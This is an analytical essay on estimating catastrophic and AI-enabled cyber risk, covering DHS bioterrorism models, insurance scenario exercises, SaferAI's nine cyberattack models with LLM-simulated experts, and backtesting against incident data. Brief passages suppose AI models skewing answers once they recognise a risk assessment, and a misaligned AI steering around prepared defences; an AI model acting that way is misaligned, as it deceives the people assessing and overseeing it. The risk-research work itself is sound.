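When real attempts are scarce, people can play the attackers, a technique called red teaming. The committee recommended it for testing the assessment's scenarios. If a red team soon finds another route after its first is blocked, the exercise shows that switching is feasible, but not how many real terrorists would switch.

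The committee proposed three kinds of model in which the attacker chooses what to do. The simplest keeps the event tree but replaces the experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions with a rule that the attacker always takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. The second adds the government's decisions. The government invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then uses what it has bought to limit the damage. The third uses game theory.

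The Department of Homeland Security objected that these attackers know too much. The US government can't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, even with its own simulations, so terrorists are unlikely to know which early choice will kill the most people. A realistic model would need data on what terrorists believe about the consequences, which nobody has.

This is a strong reason not to treat the 8,000 deaths in the example as a forecast, but the figure is still useful as the pessimistic end of a range from 1,600 to 8,000. The treatment leaves 4,800 deaths under either assumption, so a cautious government could choose it without first working out how attackers behave. SaferAI's cyberattack models hold defenders' behaviour fixed, which raises similar questions.

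### The 2010 review

The department promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates. For the 2008 update, it corrected the formula, changed how it calculated relative risk, and added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment. It also planned to start studying models of attackers' decisions in 2009. Parnell and colleagues thought none of the 2008 changes would alter the committee's findings.

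In its 2008 spending law, Congress also asked for a wider review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk analysis. A new National Research Council committee examined six of the department's models and processes and reported in 2010 that only those for natural disasters were adequate for supporting decisions. The validity and reliability of the others were "untested". The committee called the department's response to the 2008 review of its bioterrorism model incremental. The model still needed many more expert estimates than the limited knowledge of the subject could support, and it was too complex for validation or adequate sensitivity analysis.

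Flood models are an example of what the committee had in mind. Engineers have 50 to 100 years of flow measurements for a typical river and can extend the record with traces that older floods left in the landscape. They can also compare predictions with later floods. Still, mature risk assessments are often uncertain by a factor of three to ten. Deaths are especially hard to predict because only about 20 river floods in the United States have killed ten or more people since 1900.

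The committee's clearest example of false precision came from a method for scoring the security of groups of buildings. In a demonstration with made-up data for downtown Chicago, better security raised the score from 52.48 to 68.78, which the department's analysts reported as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell whether this meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% lower losses or something else. If each score were uncertain by 20%, the first could be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result. The 31.06% is only the percentage rise in the score and does not show that attacks would succeed less often.

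The department also missed chances to test parts of its models. Its modellers predicted the economic damage from Hurricane Ike but never compared this with the actual damage, because the storm took a different track from the one in the model. The National Research Council pointed out that they could have rerun the model with the real track. The modellers also modelled an influenza outbreak without comparing the results with ordinary flu seasons. Such comparisons would have tested the estimates of harm, though not the probability of an attack.

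Officials in charge of some homeland security grants cut the weight of the threat estimate in their formula from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the money depended less on assumptions about terrorists' plans. This reduced the effect of errors in the estimate but did not make it more accurate.

### Putting a price on attacks that have not happened

Insurers also have to estimate their losses from unprecedented attacks. The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares insured losses from major terrorist attacks, requires them to do this for hypothetical scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from the 2024 exercise, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta on a Tuesday morning and the wind carries it about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers had to report their likely losses from property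 damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims.

The exercise estimates the losses if the attack happens, not the probability of the attack. Part of the estimate can come from good records, since an insurer knows which buildings it covers in the area and for how much. The rest depends on assumptions, such as how long the contamination would keep the buildings closed.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI that would also cover probability. One team would write a detailed scenario, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a nerve agent. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the scenario's probability and cost. An agency would then combine these estimates with those from earlier rounds, publish them and commission another scenario. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) urges the federal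 government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The separation is meant to stop people who have written a frightening story from also deciding how likely it is. Underwriters can give a vivid scenario a probability close to zero. Very specific scenarios create another difficulty, because the total risk depends on the number of comparable places as much as on the underwriters' estimate. If underwriters put the chance of a bomb at one particular corner at one in ten million a year, the total risk is one in 1,000 a year with 10,000 comparable places and one in 100 with 100,000.

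Carpenter and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the proposal. Let λ be the yearly frequency that underwriters give an imagined catastrophe, ξ the average loss, and π the probability that an analyst who does no such exercise would think of the catastrophe anyway. That analyst's average error is then:

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

With a frequency of one in 100 years and a loss of $10 billion, the underwriters' expected loss is $100 million a year. With a π of 25%, the other analyst's estimate averages $25 million. The formula counts the $75 million difference as the analyst's error, but it measures that error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the true frequency is one in 1,000 years, the true expected loss is $10 million a year, and the analyst who skipped the exercise is closer to it than the underwriters are.

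The paper acknowledges that without an actual catastrophe "there is no reality check". It includes an error term for the underwriters' loss estimates but assumes these errors average to zero. If underwriters share a wrong belief about what AI systems can do, further rounds will repeat the error.

The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, whatever people do to prevent them, so it too fails to account for attackers who switch plans in response to defenses. Carpenter and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system might avoid the harms that people have prepared for and cause others instead, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private. But secrecy makes outside review harder. Because the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment was classified, the outside scientists who checked the National Research Council's 2008 report before publication could not read the assessment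 and had to rely on the committee's description.

An insurer that sells cover at a price based on its estimate of a catastrophe's probability has a reason to be careful, because it will pay if the catastrophe happens. This incentive is weak for rare events. An insurer that mistakes a risk of 1% a year for 0.1% has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss, during which it can undercut more careful competitors. An outsider also can't infer the probability from the premium alone, because the premium has to cover expenses, profit and the cost of holding capital as well. Selling cover determines who will bear the loss and gives them a reason to look for better evidence, but the price is not evidence that the probability is right. In the federal exercise, insurers don't even have to sell cover at the figures they report.

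## SaferAI's cyberattack models and what sensitivity analysis shows

Cyberattacks, unlike bioterrorism, happen every day, so a modeller can take at least some inputs from experience. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI raises the expected yearly damage from each kind of attack, then uses several forms of sensitivity analysis to find what the estimates depend on.

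### Nine scenarios, four factors

Each model covers one kind of attacker using one method against one kind of target. The team ranked attackers by skill and resources, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies, and consulted four cybersecurity experts on which combinations to model. They favoured attacks that are already common, dropped unrealistic ones, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

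| Attackers | Target | Attack | Estimated risk with AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms | Stealing passwords for resale | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Overloading online services | Higher |
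| Criminal syndicate | Small firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal syndicate | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level groups | Regional electric utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state-level groups | Major electric utility | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state agencies | Weapons and aerospace firms | Espionage | Lower |

The expected yearly damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 100 groups make 20 attempts each, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $250,000, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, 150 groups make 24 attempts each, 4% succeed, and each success costs $300,000, so the expected damage rises to $43.2 million a year, or 4.32 times as much.

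The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of succeeding at each stage of the attack. The team defined the stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, including initial access, privilege escalation (gaining more permissions on a system) and lateral movement (getting from one machine to others). A model includes a stage only if failing there would stop the attack, so the attack succeeds only if every included stage does.

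The team first estimated each factor for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, relying mostly on reports from governments, police and security companies. These sources cover successful attacks much better than failed ones, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only what they notice. Each baseline had one expert reviewer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the finished figures may have pulled the reviewers' own judgments towards those figures.

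### From a test score to a damage figure

To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to measure what an AI system can do. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the team ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team combined four rankings made by an AI model and asked an expert to check part of the result.

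The team represented an AI system's ability in the models by the hardest task it can solve, and assumed that it can solve all the easier ones too. They then asked experts to imagine attackers with full access to such a system and estimate how many groups would attack and how likely they would be to get through each stage.

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their differences in an online workshop and gave a second set of estimates. SaferAI estimated that this one scenario took about $10,000 and eight weeks.

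To save effort, the experts skipped any stage that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time. That is reasonable for a single stage, since AI could raise the chance of passing it by at most a factor of 1.18. But in a scenario with four such stages, raising all of them from 85% to 100% would nearly double the attack's overall chance of success.

For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the questions in the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

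The next step turns each expert's answers into a probability distribution. For probabilities the team used the beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, they used a related one called PERT, whose average is:

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $200,000 but could cost anything from $100,000 to $900,000, the average is $300,000. The average is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above that guess than below it.

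Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo sampling, produces a distribution of possible yearly damage. Using one expert at a time preserves connections between that expert's estimates, since someone who expects many attackers may also expect large losses.

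### Seven rises and two falls

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. One matched the best results of late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was the ability to solve every task in both benchmarks.

With AI of late 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. This result doesn't generalize to all cybercrime, because the team had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make little difference, so most of the estimates were likely to rise.

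The largest rise was for phishing by amateurs. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's ability to write personalised emails and collect information about victims, but neither benchmark tests those skills. The result therefore rests on a general impression of what AI can do, with little support from the benchmark scores meant to anchor it.

The two falls, for espionage and for ransomware against large firms, are probably partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. Some simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is at least possible. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. In the example above, suppose a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $200,000 but gives a range from $150,000 to $250,000. The average falls from $300,000 to $200,000, so the model shows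 a one-third drop in damage even though the best guess is unchanged. The same effect lowered individual factors in other scenarios, but rises in other factors outweighed it.

### Which factor drives the increase

If AI raises the risk 4.32 times, a defender will want to know how much of that comes from more attackers and how much from better attacks. The dollar increase attributed to each factor depends on the order of the calculation. In the invented example, doubling the success rate first adds $10 million to the original $10 million. Doubling it last, after the other factors have raised the damage to $21.6 million, adds $21.6 million.

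Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues calculate them in logarithms. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, each factor then adds the same amount whatever the order, and its share is simply:

log(rise in the factor) / log(rise in total risk)

| Factor | Rise | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase |
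|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1.5 | 0.41 | 28% |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.2 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Probability of success | 2 | 0.69 | 47% |
| Damage per success | 1.2 | 0.18 | 12% |
| Total | 4.32 | 1.46 | 100% |

(The rounded shares add up to 99%.) If some factors fall, the team divides by the sum of the absolute values instead, so a factor can have a negative share. This can mislead a casual reader, because if one factor doubles and another halves, their shares are +50% and −50% even though the total risk has not changed.

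None of the four factors dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to limited infrastructure and the risk of attracting police attention. Among the attack stages, AI tended to help most with initial access, execution (running malicious code) and impact (the final act of damage), though this varied widely between scenarios.

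SaferAI's post on the forum LessWrong, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, reports results for the ransomware scenario that human experts estimated. With AI from late 2025, privilege escalation accounted for most of the rise in attackers' success, and lateral movement contributed little. The contributions were more even for an AI system that could solve both benchmarks. A defender might conclude that lateral movement will need more attention later, if the experts were right about AI systems that did not exist yet.

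A useful test is whether a different expert's estimates produce the same ranking of factors. Suppose a second expert thinks AI would multiply the four factors by 3, 1.3, 6 and 1.4. The probability of success still comes first, with 51%, and the number of attackers second, with 31%. The ranking is unchanged, but the second expert's total rise is 33-fold, nearly eight times the first expert's.

### Which factor drives the uncertainty

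A factor can contribute much of the increase but little of the uncertainty if the experts agree on its value. In a model that only multiplies factors, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so simple sensitivity tests can't distinguish between them. The factors differ in how unsure the experts are about each one.

Borgonovo's delta measures how much learning the true value of one factor would change the distribution of total risk, averaged over the values that the factor might take. A delta of 0 means that learning the value would not change the distribution.

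Suppose the yearly damage is equally likely to be $10 million or $100 million. If learning the number of attackers always shifts the odds to 90–10 in one direction or the other, each probability moves by 0.4. Delta is half the sum of these movements, also 0.4. A factor that determined the damage completely would score 0.5, and one that left the odds at 50–50 would score 0.

In SaferAI's models, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so one good study of, say, the number of ransomware groups would leave most of it unresolved.

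But delta can only reflect doubts that the experts expressed. Suppose they are all sure that between 90 and 110 groups are active, when the true number is 1,000. Their estimate is about ten times too low, but this factor's delta will be close to zero because their range is so narrow. Anyone using delta to choose research topics will therefore put the factor at the bottom of the list.

### Stages that succeed or fail together

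Multiplying probabilities raises the same problem that common-cause failures raised for Rasmussen's reactor study. Suppose an attack has five stages, and attackers pass each one half the time. If the stages are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed, but if the same attackers pass all five, because they are skilled or the victim is careless, 50% succeed.

The models can in principle handle this dependence between stages, because the team asked experts for the probability of passing each stage given that the attacker has passed the one before. If each of the five stages has a 50% chance of success and they all succeed or fail together, the right answers are 50% for the first stage and 100% for the other four, which multiply to 50%. But experts have to keep this condition in mind through dozens of questions. An expert who thinks about each stage separately will answer 50% five times, and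 the model will return about 3%.

Sensitivity analysis of the inputs would not reveal the mistake, because varying all five answers between 40% and 60% gives results from 1% to 8%, far below 50%. To see how much the result depends on the model's structure, an analyst would have to change that structure by linking the stages.

A model that wrongly assumes the stages are independent can overstate the uplift from AI even as it understates the risk. If AI raises the chance of success at each stage from 50% to 60%, the chance of a successful attack increases by a factor of 2.5 when the stages are independent, but only 1.2 when they succeed or fail together.

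Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption that parameters are independent "rarely justified", since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating the dependencies between parameters takes a lot of work, because experts would have to judge every pair, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

The four main factors can also be linked. Suppose high profits attract more criminals, so that a year is equally likely to have 100 successful attacks costing $1 million each or 1,000 costing $10 million each. The average damage is about $5 billion a year, but multiplying the average number of attacks (550) by the average cost ($5.5 million) gives only about $3 billion.

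### Human experts and simulated ones

Murray and colleagues had no record of outcomes to test the nine human experts against, so they compared the experts with each other. They reasoned that an expert should give a wide range when their best guess is far from the group's average, and can give a narrow one when it is close. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between distance from the average and width of the range, which they call coherence. The scores ran from 0.08, almost no relation, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

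A low score suggests that the expert's stated ranges mean little, which matters because the final distribution is built from them. The score does not measure accuracy, since an expert who confidently disagrees with eight mistaken colleagues would score badly. Some individual answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability on one factor.

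In a panel of nine, one person can change the average a lot. If eight experts expect damage to double and the ninth expects a fortyfold rise, the average is 6.2 and the median is 2. The human estimates were lopsided in this way, with the average total risk above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated results. Recalculating the average with each expert left out in turn takes little work and shows how much it depends on a single person.

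The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply when the estimates are combined, so if three quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In some cases, the humans' estimates of AI's effect on total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones, a difference that comparing only the probabilities would have missed.

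Some simulated estimates also fell as the AI system in the question became more capable. This is incoherent, because the question stated that the better system could still do everything the weaker one could. An internal check was enough to find this error, without any data on real attacks. The total risk based on the humans' estimates rose steadily, but this is weak evidence that the humans were right. They saw all five tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give rising answers.

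*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) followed up on these differences by putting the same ransomware questions to simulated panels running on two other AI models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The panels' estimates were again close to the human medians on probabilities and further away on counts. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates of uplift from highly capable AI were higher than the human figures, while the GPT-5.1 panel's were closer to them, so simulated experts are not always more cautious than human ones.

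Lorenz and Fritz's most instructive result concerns the size of ransoms. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those victims pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level.

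The agreement of four out of five simulated experts was not strong support for their answer, because all four had misread the question in the same way. Most of a second panel, running on a different company's model, had made the same mistake. Lorenz and Fritz noticed because they could read the reasoning and compare the simulated experts' answers with human ones. That comparison isn't possible for eight of SaferAI's nine scenarios, which have no human answers.

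On these questions, the choice of role made less difference than the choice of AI model. Different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after they had seen a summary of each other's arguments. The same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Changing the model is therefore a better test than adding more roles.

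Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on questions with known answers, asking them to predict an AI agent's benchmark score from other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But across the five AI models in the study, the experts' plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These results are good evidence that AI models can predict test scores, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how many criminals will take up ransomware, the kind of question on which the panels disagreed.

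Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the tool that estimates the danger from AI is an AI system of the same kind. More capable systems might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and skew their answers.

### Many small questions or one big one

A commenter named Fabien objected to the whole approach described in SaferAI's LessWrong post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. He suggested showing cybersecurity experts a new AI system and asking them directly how much yearly damage to expect. He thought this would be more accurate than multiplying dozens of small estimates, particularly when the experts know more about the system than just its benchmark scores.

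His main reason was that the multiplication leaves out factors that could dominate the total. If attacks become very profitable, their number may rise sharply. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. An expert can take all of this into account when asked for the total, but not when asked about lateral movement.

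SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They cited a textbook that reports better results from decomposition, but noted that the underlying studies date from 1988 to 1996 and may not apply to their kind of model. They weren't sure whether the gain remains after the separate estimates are multiplied together. But they argued that a single overall estimate would not show which stage or factor the risk comes from, or where two experts disagree.

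Fabien answered that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have already decided that for them. Suppose all nine experts give the same figures for every factor, and these multiply to $50 million a year, but four of them expect $1 billion because they think the first successes would attract imitators. The model's estimate will be $50 million with a narrow range, which hides the disagreement.

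The authors reasonably replied that people who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions make sure they are all thinking about the same one. They conceded that the models' biggest weakness was probably that they are static, but doubted that direct questions would handle this better.

Decomposition seems better for locating a disagreement and choosing what to defend. But risk thresholds are set on the total, where Fabien's objection seems strong, and the authors defend decomposition mostly as an aid to explanation. Decomposition is also easy to combine with direct estimates of the total. If experts' estimates of the parts multiply to $50 million but the same experts directly estimate $500 million, either the model omits something they consider important or they contradict themselves. The authors said they wanted to use direct estimates to calibrate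 the detailed ones, but had lacked the time and money.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study published by the research organisation GovAI, used the direct method for programs that spread between computers by themselves. When respondents assumed that one particular AI capability had become widely available, their median probability of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small, and an estimate given as a single total would not show whether the respondent had overlooked something.

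### What varying the inputs can't reach

Sensitivity analysis can only vary factors that a model contains. SaferAI's models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities, so they have no factor for safeguards that block some of those abilities. They also assume that defences stay as they were before AI. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes a different kind of model that includes defences explicitly. Experts would have to estimate how well those defences work, and the model would need further extensions to represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other in turn.

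Rare, very large losses are another gap, and the most important one for catastrophes. The experts estimated average damage, and Murray and colleagues doubt that people can intuitively account for extreme cases in an average. In the invented example, a successful attack with AI costs $300,000. If one success in 1,000 instead cost $1 billion, the average would rise to $1.3 million. That overlooked possibility would increase the expected damage by as much as AI did. Delta would not reflect it unless at least one expert had included such a loss in their range.

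Whole scenarios can be missing too. Suppose the nine models' estimates added up to $1 billion a year, and a tenth kind of attack that nobody had thought of would cost $4 billion. Every test described here would give the same result as if the tenth did not exist. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach. Because scenarios can be missing, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many such models are in effect lower bounds on the total risk. That holds only if the models don't overestimate the risk from the scenarios they include, which sensitivity analysis can't establish either.

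SaferAI's team advised against basing decisions on the models' exact figures and thought the models were better suited to comparing priorities. In the LessWrong post, they called comparison with real incidents essential and said they had not yet done it.

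## Checking cyber risk models against recorded AI misuse

Criminals and spies constantly attack computer systems, so SaferAI's models predict things that insurers, governments and AI developers already count. In its LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI invited people with access to incident data to help compare the models' predictions with that data. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet. The existing records are probably good enough to reveal a wildly exaggerated forecast, but too rough to show which of several moderate forecasts is more accurate.

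### What developers have disclosed

In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described an espionage campaign in which attackers used AI both for advice and to carry out the attacks. Anthropic considered it the first documented large-scale cyberattack conducted with little human involvement. The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* from Chubb, a large insurer, lists technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies among the targets, but its summary of the campaign gives no figure for the damage.

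SaferAI's espionage model estimates that the AI of late 2025 lowered the risk. The campaign fits poorly with that estimate, because the attackers had AI do most of the work. But the model predicts yearly damage to weapons and aerospace firms, and a single campaign against other targets, with no damage figure, can't refute that prediction.

Later disclosures give larger numbers. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. *Hackers Used Claude to Hunt for Secrets in 1.8 Million Android Apps* (Paganini, 2026)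 takes its headline from one of these cases, where "secrets" are things like passwords and access keys left in an app's code.

None of these numbers measures harm. One gang can open many accounts, and the 1.8 million is the size of the search, not the number of working passwords it found. Anthropic also says it chose its cases for being notable and novel, not typical. A company that publishes its ten most striking cases every year will publish ten whether misuse has doubled or halved. Such cases can refute a claim that attackers can't do something, but counting them can't test a predicted growth rate.

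Incident databases have a similar weakness, because their counts can rise even when criminals use AI no more often than before. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) drew on AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Its dataset has 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the following 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. Crime accounts for only part of these counts, which would also grow if more people used AI products or if journalists paid more attention to them.

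### What insurers and governments count

Insurers do record financial losses. Chubb tracks the number of claims per policy and the average cost per claim. In the United States, claims per policy fell sharply between 2020 and 2022, which Chubb credits to better security. Since then, they have generally risen among small and large firms and held steadier among medium-sized ones. The average cost per claim has been stable for small firms but has climbed steeply for large ones.

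SaferAI's estimates for late 2025 showed ransomware risk rising for small firms and falling for large ones. Chubb's claims data are weak evidence for or against these estimates because the totals cover every kind of cyber claim. A rise in claims from small firms fits the first estimate, and more expensive claims from large firms seem to contradict the second. Chubb attributes the rising costs partly to business interruption and partly to lawsuits over privacy and stolen data. In one of its examples, which involved no attacker, a company paid about $6.5 million to settle thousands of complaints about tracking software on its own website. Chubb also defines "small" differently by region, as revenue of up to $99 million in its American figures and up to $10 million in its European ones.

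A single attack can dominate a country's total cyber losses for a year. In August 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and affected more than 5,000 British organisations. Chubb puts the company's pre-tax loss at £485 million and the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. An analyst comparing British losses in 2024 and 2025 would get very different results depending on which figure they used, and either could hide a real change in everyday crime.

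Official statistics also miss attacks that victims don't report. *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate*, a blog post from the cyber-risk company Resilience, cites the British government's 2025/2026 survey of security breaches, in which only 40% of businesses that had noticed a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the business. Police totals omit the unreported attacks, and neither they nor the survey include attacks that victims never noticed.

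### How a backtest would run

To test the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, an analyst first needs to save a dated copy of every estimate and formula. Otherwise, a modeller who sees losses triple can adjust the factors until the model produces the same increase. The analyst also needs to record assumptions about how capable the attackers' AI will be and how many attackers will use it. Murray and colleagues say that their results are illustrative and not a forecast of real risk in the coming years, so these assumptions are needed to turn a what-if estimate into a prediction.

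In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest predicting the number of "double extortion" attacks per criminal group, in which the group both locks a victim's files and steals copies. Their model implies that each group will carry out many more of these attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench. They expect the rise to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice.

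This is a good candidate because it concerns one factor of the model and doesn't depend on loss figures, but it could still mislead. According to their other report, the Cl0p gang, once well known for double extortion, increasingly just steals data. If other gangs do the same, double extortion could become rarer even while AI helps every gang carry out more attacks. Counting all extortion attacks per gang would avoid this problem.

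Then the analyst fixes the period and the source, for example the claims of one insurer's small American customers in 2025 and 2027. Switching insurers halfway could itself produce a rise or a fall. The analyst also decides in advance which results would count as a failure. If the model predicts a fourfold rise, these might be anything below twofold or above eightfold. Nobody looks at the data until all this is settled, and the analyst publishes the result whatever it is.

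Safe Security, which sells cyber risk models, has described backtesting a model unrelated to AI on eight organisations that had suffered breaches. Its analysts entered each organisation's revenue, staff numbers, industry and location, and made assumptions about its defences, such as whether it encrypted personal data. Those assumptions greatly affected the results. An analyst who already knows the loss can easily choose assumptions that reproduce it, which is a reason to fix them beforehand. Because all eight organisations had been breached, the backtest could check the predicted cost of a breach but not the predicted frequency of breaches.

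### A tenfold rise that nobody sees

If a model predicted a tenfold rise in yearly losses and losses stayed flat, Murray and colleagues would review its estimates and its choice of variables.

That seems right for a model of all cybercrime, but a rise in losses from a single scenario can be hard to detect in the total. If one kind of attack causes $200 million of the $10 billion a country loses to cybercrime each year, a tenfold rise in those losses increases the total by 18%, to $11.8 billion. That increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary growth.

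Slow adoption would also hide the effect, because SaferAI's estimates describe attackers who all have full access to AI. Suppose that AI multiplies the damage by k for attackers who use it, and that those attackers caused a share a of the damage before. Total damage then rises by a factor of:

1 + a(k − 1)

If the multiplier k is 10 and the adoption rate a is 10%, total damage rises only 1.9 times. A modeller could defend the tenfold estimate against almost any lower figure by claiming that few criminals have adopted AI. That claim might be true, but it is convincing only if the modeller stated the adoption rate in advance.

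### How under-reporting protects rival predictions

In an invented example, one model predicts ransomware losses will double in two years and another predicts they will rise fivefold. The police record $100 million in losses in the first year and $300 million two years later. Victims reported 40% of their losses in the first year, so the true figure was $250 million. Nobody knows what share they reported in the later year. It may have risen because of a new reporting law, or fallen because more victims were small firms that told no one.

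| Share of losses reported in the later year | True losses in that year | True rise |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $500 million | 2 times |
| 40% | $750 million | 3 times |
| 24% | $1,250 million | 5 times |
| 12% | $2,500 million | 10 times |

If the analyst can establish only that the share was between 24% and 60%, both models remain consistent with the data. The data would still rule out a model that predicted a tenfold rise, because that would require a share of 12%. They would also rule out a model that predicted no rise, because true losses would then be $250 million, which is less than the police recorded.

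Better information about reporting would help more than further years of the same statistics. Suppose a survey of 300 victims in the later year finds that 40% reported their losses. The margin of error is about six percentage points, which puts the true rise between 2.6 and 3.5 times and contradicts both models. (This assumes that victims who report lose about as much as those who stay silent.)

Even poor data might settle a tenfold disagreement like the one between SaferAI's human and simulated experts over small-firm ransomware, so such disagreements are probably the most useful place to start checking the models.

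### When the hypothetical AI arrives

The higher of SaferAI's two levels of AI ability, called "saturated", describes a system that can solve every task in both Cybench and BountyBench. Such a system was still hypothetical in 2025.

Models reached that level on Cybench within months. The best score that SaferAI used for 2025 was 55%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, gives 100% for both that model and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. These scores are for single attempts at the 35 of 40 puzzles that the company's test setup could run.

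Whether AI has saturated BountyBench is less clear. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* records results for ten AI agents, but for only 28% of the possible agent-task pairings. Scores also depend heavily on the kind of task. An article by the Stanford AI Lab gives 2025 scores of 40% to 67.5% for exploiting flaws and 45% to 60% for repairing them, far above the 12.5% that SaferAI took as the state of the art. Anyone who claims that AI has saturated BountyBench therefore has to specify the kind of task.

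Other tests suggest that the strongest systems of 2026 are at least close. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a Claude Mythos model completed every simulated attack set by the UK government's AI Security Institute. But *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* found that estimated risk depended much more on BountyBench than on Cybench, so the missing BountyBench score matters more than the Cybench score we have.

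If both benchmarks are saturated, estimates that were hypothetical in 2025 are now predictions about the present. Murray and colleagues report that total risk at saturation is again significantly higher than with the AI of late 2025. In the ransomware models, more criminals attack small firms and succeed far more often, while successful attacks on large firms increase only modestly. The simulated experts thought that the AI of late 2025 could not help much with the sophisticated methods needed to attack a major electric utility, but that a system that saturated the benchmarks probably could.

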